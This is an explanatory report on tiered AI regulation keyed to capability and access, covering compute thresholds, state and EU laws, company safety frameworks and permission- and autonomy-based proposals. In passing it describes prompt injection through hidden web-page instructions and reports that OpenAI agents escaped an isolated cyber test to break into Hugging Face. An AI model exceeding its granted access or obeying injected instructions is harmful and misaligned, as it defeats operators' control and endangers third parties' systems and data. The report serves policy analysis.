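# Tiered AI regulation by combined capability and access: autonomous agents with credentials, biological design tools and offensive cyber systems

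## Capability, access and tiers: the basic ideas

Tiered regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sorts AI systems into classes and places stricter controls on the higher ones. Some proposals reserve the highest class for systems that combine dangerous capabilities with broad access to other computers, accounts or laboratories. Access matters because it affects how much harm the same model can do. If an employee asks a language model to summarize a memo and it makes a mistake, the employee gets a poor summary. Suppose the company then gives that model credentials for its production servers, the machines that run its live service, and asks it to fix a fault. A mistake can now take the service down, and an outsider who manages to steer the model can reach the customers' data.

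### Capability and access

Capability means what a system can do when well prompted and equipped, as far as tests can show. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. Changing those conditions can change the results. Outside groups reportedly improved the scaffolding of some models, the software around a model that lets it plan, remember and use tools, and got stronger cyber performance than pre-release tests had measured. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, defines capability more narrowly as what a model can reliably perform. The wider definition is more cautious for dangerous skills, since an attacker who can retry needs only an occasional success.

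Access means what a system can reach and act on: networks, accounts, data, software tools, laboratory equipment and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, from its permissions, meaning its authorisation to take particular actions, such as running code or making a payment. It also lists "criticality", meaning how much depends on whatever the system touches. Permission to restart a machine, for example, matters much more in a power grid than in a test laboratory. Terminology varies between documents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the terms deployment context, affordances and permissions, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses "affordance" for what a model's setting lets it do.

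An operator's settings show only granted access, which is the access the operator meant to give. Obtainable access is whatever the system could actually gain, for instance by finding a password in a file or exploiting a flaw, and it can be far larger. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obtainable access depends partly on capability, because a more skilled system can gain more access from the same starting point.

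### Agents and autonomy

An agent is an AI system that plans a series of actions and carries them out using tools, with limited human direction. The user states a goal, and the agent's software passes it to the model along with a list of available tools. The model picks a tool, and the software runs it and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes much the same cycle and notes that an agent may repeat it several times within one task.

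The line between agents and ordinary chatbots is disputed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, declines to choose among the existing definitions. A catalogue can leave the question open, but legislators who impose duties on "agents" have to define which systems the word covers.

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It ranks agents from least to most autonomous by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and gets help from the agent on request. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, and a consultant gives feedback on work that the agent plans and runs. An approver only approves, and an observer only watches.

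The essay treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. In one of its examples, an agent can call only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy and almost no access. In another, an agent has many powerful tools but asks for its user's consent before each action. A rule based on autonomy alone would cover the first agent and could miss the second.

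### What a credential lets an agent do

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a computer system under some identity. Before a server carries out a request, it normally establishes who is asking (identification), whether they can prove it (authentication) and what they may do (authorisation). A credential supplies the proof, and many tokens also list the actions they permit. Because the server checks only the credential, it can't tell an agent using an employee's token from the employee. Companies can avoid this by giving agents their own identities, which is one of the practices that Booth and colleagues want to develop.

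A single credential can give an agent wide access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a user who lets an agent log in to a code-hosting service with one common type of access token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data as well as read it, in every repository the user can access. In a large company, one agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud servers and payments at the same time, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

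Checking such permissions one at a time can miss the danger. For example, an agent may have no access to sensitive data but still be able to approve someone else's access to it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses this case to show how permissions that look harmless individually can add up to a serious risk. The danger can also come from an outsider rather than the agent itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies to agents an old computer security problem called the "confused deputy", in which an outsider without a credential tricks a program that has one into misusing it. With a language model, the trick may be just an instruction hidden in a web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

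### Model, system and deployment

A law can attach its duties to a model, a system or a deployment. A model is the trained program, such as GPT-5. A system is the product that a developer builds around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A deployment is one system used in one setting, such as a bank's customer-service agent with that bank's accounts, permissions and staff.

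The choice matters because different people control capability and access. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer much as a person does. It assigns responsibility for the model's tendencies to its developers, for permissions and tools to the teams that deploy it, and for approval during use to operators and end users. It warns that careful training may not make a deployment safe if the model has broad permissions. A developer can test a model for dangerous skills before release but cannot know which servers a customer will later connect to it. The customer knows which servers are connected but usually cannot run such tests.

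Open-weight models widen this gap because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what tools people connect to them. Only the people running the copies can then perform duties that would otherwise depend on the developer's continuing control, such as monitoring use.

### Biological design tools

A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, can do many unrelated tasks. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs proteins, genes or other biological material. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes the two. A language model learns mainly from human text and returns explanations or instructions that any literate person can read. A design tool learns from material such as protein and gene sequences, and typically returns another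 sequence or a molecular structure. Its usual user is a scientist who can frame the design problem. Someone must still make and test the result in a laboratory, because many AI-generated designs do not work. Sandbrink classifies models by their output, not their architecture, so a language model trained on genetic sequences counts as a design tool.

Design tools can also be far smaller than language models. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) compared RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting how proteins fold, with GPT-4, then the most capable language model. RoseTTAFold had 130 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and would have cost about US$10,000 to train at the prices of the time. The reported figures for GPT-4 were 1.8 trillion parameters and US$63 million. A university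 laboratory can afford US$10,000, and academic groups in many countries build such tools and publish them openly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, a category somewhat wider than design tools. Almost as many of these were released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

The two kinds of model overlap more than their definitions suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes some large biological models as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks within biology. It also reports that general-purpose agents can now operate specialised biological tools for users who give instructions in ordinary language. Sandbrink anticipated this pairing. He argued that language models would lower the barriers for people with little expertise, that design tools would increase the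 worst harm experts could do, and that together they might enable many more people to cause that greater harm. His evidence came largely from the history of weapons programmes, so the argument is a forecast. Little research has yet measured how much easier a chat interface makes these tools to use, or how that affects the overall risk.

### Offensive cyber capability

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems. It includes finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them and moving from one compromised machine to the next. Most of these skills have a lawful use. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their own systems and find the weak points before a criminal does. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, reportedly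 foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025.

A test can show that a model is good at finding software flaws, but not who will benefit. That depends on who gets the model and how fast each side can put it to use. Defenders in critical sectors need assurance that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers face no such constraint.

### Tiers, triggers and controls

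A tier is a class of systems subject to the same set of legal or voluntary controls, which are stricter in higher tiers. A trigger is the fact that places a system in a tier, such as the computing power used to train it, a test result or a permission given to the system. Triggers are used as a proxy for the harm a system will do, because nobody can measure that harm in advance. A trigger is useful only if somebody can check it.

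AI companies already use tiers voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" under its own framework, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3. Both companies added safeguards without definitive evidence that their model had reached the relevant capability threshold. Anthropic said it did so because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had reached it. Uncertainty about a capability, as well as proof of it, can therefore trigger stricter safeguards.

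The controls that a top tier can carry fall on different people and attach at different points:

| Control | What it requires | Where it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer or deployer obtains official permission first | Model, system or deployment |
| Testing before release | The developer or an outside evaluator measures dangerous skills and tries to defeat the safeguards | Model or system |
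| Vetted users | The provider checks who users are before opening capabilities that it withholds from the public ("trusted access") | Model or system |
| Isolation | The operator runs the system in a closed environment with restricted files and network connections | Deployment |
| Limited credentials | The operator issues only the keys that the task needs, for as long as it needs them | Deployment |
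| Human approval | A person reviews specified actions before the agent takes them | System or deployment |
| Logging | The operator keeps a record of the agent's actions, permissions and results | System or deployment |
| Incident reports | The developer or deployer informs an authority of serious failures and misuse | Model, system or deployment |
| Shutdown | The operator can stop the system and cancel its credentials | Deployment |

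Limiting credentials follows from least privilege, a 1970s principle under which every user or program holds only the permissions its job requires. Companies have usually set permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's credentials for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is possible for agents because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. The paper also argues that an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential that the operator never issued. That is correct, but the agent could still find a different credential or exploit a flaw that makes credentials unnecessary.

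Current practice falls well short of least privilege. Agents are valuable because they are flexible, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. A tighter design would also limit what each tool call may contain, such as the recipient or amount of a payment, and how much authority an agent may pass to a helper agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares agents with phone apps, which must ask before they read a user's data, and finds that current agents offer only limited controls of that kind. Least privilege is also inherently difficult to apply to agents because an operator may be unable to predict which actions a task will require. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to set it in such cases but did not propose an answer.

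A company that uses an agent needs outside help to isolate it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks cloud platforms to supply the closed environments, and asks deployers to require fresh authorisation whenever an agent would go beyond its task. Human approval works only if the approver pays attention, and people tend to accept what an automated system proposes without much scrutiny. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes altogether.

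All of these controls cost money, take time or make a system less useful, so it matters a lot which systems are subject to them. People disagree about which facts should put a system in the top tier. Some would use the model's capability, some the permissions it holds, some the two together, and some who builds and uses it. Some critics would have no tiers at all.

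## Setting the tier by the model: compute and measured capability

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws for the most powerful AI models. Under each law, a company's duties begin with the model it trains, whatever its customers later connect that model to. Supporters of this approach accept that access affects how much harm a model can do, but they argue that regulators can find the model more easily than anything else, and before it causes any harm.

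### The case for classifying the model

Very few companies can train such a model. The state laws apply above 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single calculations, such as multiplications, on numbers with decimals. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a company with 10,000 of them would have to run them continuously for more than nine months to reach the threshold. Only a handful of models had passed it by July 2026, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A regulator can keep track of the companies behind so few models much more easily than it could track every business that gives an agent a password, which would hardly be possible.

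A company also knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training, whereas it can test for dangerous skills only once a model exists. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill that rewrote the state's AI law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins a large enough training run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that training compute correlates with capability and that outsiders can verify it. Because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, they defend it only as a first filter for choosing models to test more closely.

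The model is also a single point of control. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, every product built on that model starts with the same protection. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, considers it unlikely that companies would train separate versions of such expensive models for different jurisdictions, so a European rule about the model could also change what Americans use.

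Finally, some harms don't require the model to have special access. A model capable of guiding someone through making a biological weapon could do so through a chat window alone, because the user would carry out the steps. New York's list of catastrophic risks begins with "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A rule based only on permissions would put a chatbot with no tools in the lowest tier, however dangerous its answers were.

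### The European Union's threshold

Researchers usually estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold and below the American one.

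The EU's AI Act sets two training-compute thresholds for general-purpose models. According to CSET, providers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations must meet transparency duties and follow copyright law. The law presumes that models above 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall in this class. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

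A provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure it against attack and theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

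The voluntary Code of Practice gives these duties more detail, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. The Code uses measured capability by requiring a company that signs to define measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that none of its models has reached. The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far, and leave a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that understate what a model can do. It may release a model only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable.

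The weakness is that each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. CSET argues that fixing the criteria beforehand at least stops a company from relaxing them just before a launch. That would improve on 2025, when, by CSET's account, almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk. But the public may find it hard to check whether companies keep to their criteria, because companies need only publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only in some cases. Meta said it would not sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported it.

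### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share most of their definitions. Each covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
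| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

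The dates and deadlines for California come from Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives the date of New York's final version, and Carahsoft, a technology reseller, lists the Illinois penalties. In New York and Illinois, the deadline for reporting an incident drops to 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

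The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. It is less clear how the count applies when one company modifies another's model. New York's January bill defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the necessary amount of computing power. Read literally, that definition excludes a small company that downloads an open-weight frontier model and uses a little compute to remove its safeguards.

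According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also register with the state, publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their own models internally. Even these laws don't classify by the model alone, since they also consider the company's revenue. The January bill also exempts accredited New York colleges doing academic research, and it applies its main civil penalties only to large developers, so smaller developers face little penalty for ignoring their duties.

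The threshold for reporting an incident is high. The January bill counts the theft of a model's weights only if death or injury results, and it defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent broke into another company's servers and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report this only if the damage was enormous or the model had also deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Regulators could therefore miss incidents from which they would learn a great deal about what agents do with their access.

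Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the yearly audit as the most significant difference from the other two laws. In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the developer's compliance with its duties, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

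A finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models outside its trigger, whether from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The argument that there is only a small group to supervise also weakens over time. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although one company may train many of them.

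### Changes in late 2026

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. The state also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could give the state its own expertise, so it wouldn't have to rely entirely on companies' accounts of their models.

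Congress has been considering a federal version with the same compute threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with a clause that would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new draft would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes. There was still no comprehensive federal law at the start of December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on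 AI Regulation* (2026).

Utah's HB 286 used the same compute and revenue thresholds and passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### How companies tier by measured capability

Compute determines which companies the state laws cover, but the safeguards a model needs depend on capability thresholds that the companies write themselves. New York's bill requires a large developer to define these thresholds in its safety framework and permits several tiers of them. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, so a voluntary tier can become enforceable. The company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework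 that, according to Crowell & Moring, was designed to match the three state laws.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets tiers for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it could open up new routes to such harm. In biology, a High model can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat, while a Critical model might let an expert develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, since it could be stolen or cause harm before release. In September 2026, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the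 first time, GPT-6 Astra. Axios had reported in August that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules, so later versions of the framework may define the tiers differently.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers help, typically to more skilled and better-funded people, with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. For models that reach CB-1, Anthropic uses the kind of safeguards it first built for AI Safety Level 3, including software that detects and blocks dangerous exchanges, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

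Anthropic loosened the requirements attached to CB-2 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. The new one separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the industry, and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a model crossed CB-2, the company would therefore have to account for the danger publicly, but would not automatically have to stop work. Competition can thus weaken a voluntary tier even when the definition of the capability stays the same.

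Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company tests models regularly and sets warning thresholds below these levels to give itself time to respond. When a model reaches a level, Google DeepMind decides how strongly to protect the weights and prepares a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It reviews that case before releasing the model outside the company. For the most advanced AI research skills, it also reviews the case before large-scale internal use, because a model could do damage without being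 released.

The US government has begun to set a capability threshold. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring advanced cyber skills. The resulting framework is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory approval before release. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* warns that developers may learn the exact threshold only when the government applies it to them. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to stay just under the threshold, but developers lose one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which is knowing their tier before they build anything.

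Measured capability is closer than compute to what regulators care about. A capability test would flag a small model with dangerous skills that a compute threshold would miss. The drawback is that the tier then depends on how well the model is tested, and under companies' own frameworks the tester is often the company that wants to sell the model.

### The same model with different access

If one company runs a model on a computer with no network connection and another gives the same model control of the switches in a power grid, a tier based only on the model is the same for both. A tier strict enough for the grid burdens the first company for little benefit, while one that suits the isolated computer is far too lax for the grid.

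Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the EU's AI Act assumes people can draw a clear boundary around a model or system when it goes into use, and that its risks will then stay fairly stable. Agents fit this assumption badly because they choose tools and adapt as they work. Their example is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran office vending machines. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The difference seems to have come more from the people around the agent than from its access, but its performance in one office was still a poor guide to its performance in the other.

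The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mainly Chinese experts and companies, defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a fixed compute threshold, but adds that the boundary also depends on a system's tools, permissions and operating environment.

How much the objection matters depends on what the tier requires. The state laws mostly require published documents, risk assessments and incident reports. These cost a developer about the same whether its customers use the model for memos or for power stations, and little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Requiring every user of a model to isolate it, or to have a person approve each action, would be much harder to justify.

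Defenders of model-based tiers reply that access can change after release even if the model's abilities don't. A customer can connect an isolated model to a company's email in an afternoon, so a tier based on access at release could quickly become out of date. The problem is worse with open-weight models, which the developer can't recall. It therefore makes sense to test and secure a capable model before release on the assumption that somebody will eventually give it wide access.

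The EU's Code of Practice partly meets the objection by requiring a new risk assessment when the way a model is used or built into other systems changes substantially. But that duty falls on the developer, who may not know about the change. The reply supports having a model tier but gives little reason to rely on that tier alone. The National Law Review points out that buying an AI application does not by itself bring a business under the developer rules in New York's RAISE Act. An electricity company could connect a frontier model to its switches without taking on any duty under the Act.

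## Setting the tier by the permissions an agent holds

A rule based on permissions would cover an electricity company that connects a frontier model to its switches. The company's duties would begin when it gave an agent control of the switches, regardless of who trained the model or how much computing power the training took.

### The case for regulating authority

Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argued for such a rule in an article for the news site Common Dreams in September 2026. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance. Tsipursky wants Congress to pursue that question, but he expects developers to spend years debating what "human-level" means while they keep deploying agents. He thinks Congress can already attach duties to an agent's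 power to reach a protected database, run code or make a payment, because whether an agent has those powers is a matter of fact.

Under Tsipursky's proposal, controls become stricter as an agent's authority grows. An assistant that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent with access to payroll, customer records, cloud infrastructure or industrial systems would need controls such as an isolated environment, limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, strict logs, a cap on how fast it can act and a reliable way to shut it down. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within a fixed period, with enough technical evidence for outsiders to reconstruct what the agent did and which permissions it had. Tsipursky expects the tiers to speed up adoption, because a company could roll out a writing assistant without following rules meant for its most powerful agents.

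His argument works well against a "human-level" threshold, but the laws now in force or about to take effect don't use one. Whether a training run used 10²⁶ operations is as much a matter of fact as whether an agent holds a database permission. Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run, but permissions are easy to check only for someone who can inspect the company's systems.

Permissions can also be less clear-cut than Tsipursky suggests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, discusses agents whose main tool is a computer with a browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do on that machine. If the user has logged in to a bank, the agent can make payments even though nobody gave it a payment tool. A regulator would have to check what the agent can reach as well as which tools the operator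 listed. Agents also sometimes exceed the access they were given, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack that prompted Tsipursky's article.

### Autonomy levels and certificates

A permission is more dangerous when nobody is watching how the agent uses it, so several proposals classify agents partly or wholly by their autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and co-authors, defines five levels, from 1, where the user operates the agent, to 5, where the user observes and has no control except an emergency off-switch.

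Feng and co-authors propose "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer would give an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the non-profit evaluator METR, a working copy of the agent and a written case that it never exceeds the level claimed. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later added a tool that could alter a database, or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it. Minor changes could go through a faster review.

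The essay also suggests a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without user involvement. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the tasks with more and more user involvement, starting with simple approvals, until the agent succeeds. The level depends on how much involvement the agent needed.

This test seems to make the level depend on capability again. A weak agent that its developer designed to run unsupervised would get a low level because it fails alone and succeeds with help, even though nobody would be there to help it in real use. The essay gives another reason for caution about the levels. A level 4 agent that can make money on its own after one click of approval poses much the same risks as a level 5 agent that doesn't need the click.

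### Autonomy and liability

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank brief, uses autonomy to help decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. Its five levels depend on how general the agent's functions are, who controls when and how it acts, and which outside tools and environments it can reach. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would bear more of it at levels 4 and 5.

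The model for this is British law on automated vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the manufacturer or software developer, not the person in charge of the car, is criminally liable for the way it drives while it is driving itself. A 2018 act protects users from civil claims, and insurers compensate victims quickly before recovering the money from whoever was responsible. Interface expects that a similar approach to agents would reward good design. A developer facing heavier liability at level 5 might instead build a level 3 or 4 agent that asks for approval before it spends money.

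Interface acknowledges that the comparison has weaknesses. No automated vehicles were in use on British roads when it published the brief, so there was little evidence that the law worked. The 2024 Act also requires official authorisation before a vehicle can use the roads, and agents have no equivalent. Users who expect to escape liability might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so the brief proposes that users keep some responsibility for choosing and overseeing the agent.

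A car's manufacturer largely decides what the car can do, but an agent's credentials often come from the customer. If a business gives a highly autonomous agent access to its payroll, shifting liability to the developer could excuse the business, even though it made the most dangerous decision.

### Limiting the number of steps

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025), from IBM Research in Tokyo, proposes limiting how long an agent can act without a person. Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. He argues that training compute is a poor guide to what agents can do because much of their reasoning ability comes from computation during use. That computation is hard to count, since an agent can store the results and reuse them later.

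Developers can remove obviously dangerous actions from those an agent may take, but Osogami worries that thousands of individually harmless actions could still add up to a disaster. He would regulate the sequence of actions, because an agent can record what it does, whereas nobody can observe the whole state of the world to see whether this is happening.

In its simplest form, the rule raises the limit one action at a time. If experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk, Osogami would treat sequences of T actions as acceptable, and agents could take T actions before a person had to intervene. If those sequences also proved to carry very low risk, the limit could rise to T + 1. The count might include only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and leave out the agent's internal reasoning. A developer would submit the list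 of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe, and a regulator would decide whether to allow the deployment.

The evidence would be very hard to gather because testers could try only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of tool calls. The code-hosting token described earlier gives an agent about 40 tools, so ten calls allow 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, sequences, even ignoring what the agent writes into each call. A good record would show that the sequences agents usually take are safe, but an agent with a harmful goal might choose quite different ones.

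Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk, and he presents the rule as a baseline for further research. When several agents work together, he would count the actions of the whole group, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. He expects and intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

### Scoring an agent's permissions

The most detailed of these schemes is a scoring system that companies can apply to their own agents. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Several describe permissions directly:

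| Dimension | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action authority | Reads or advises only | Creates or changes content | Carries out full transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable |
| Control over other agents | None | Supervises other agents | Runs whole fleets of agents |
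| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Memory | None | Within a session | Long-term |

A single score of 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does level 5 on Feng and co-authors' scale. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging the scores can't hide one serious danger. Low-risk agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Medium-risk agents also need controls such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and high-risk agents need controls such as third-party validation. The company should reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change.

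Under the scheme's thresholds, the highest single score in effect decides an agent's tier. The scheme also averages the scores, which Liu and colleagues say separates medium-risk agents from low-risk ones, but the average can't change the result. An agent that scores 1 on everything has an average of 1 and is low-risk, while an agent with even one 2 is already medium-risk.

That makes the top tier very broad. A research assistant that remembers its user's preferences from month to month has long-term memory, so it is in the same tier as an agent that can empty a company's bank account. None of the twelve dimensions measures how skilled the underlying model is, so replacing the model with a much better one could leave every score unchanged.

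### What governments ask for

Singapore's non-binding framework for agentic AI distinguishes agents confined to a sandbox, a closed environment where they can't affect other systems, from agents that reach the organisation's own systems or outside services. It also separates permission to read data from permission to change it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes the framework as guidance to organisations. Singapore has no law specifically on AI, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*.

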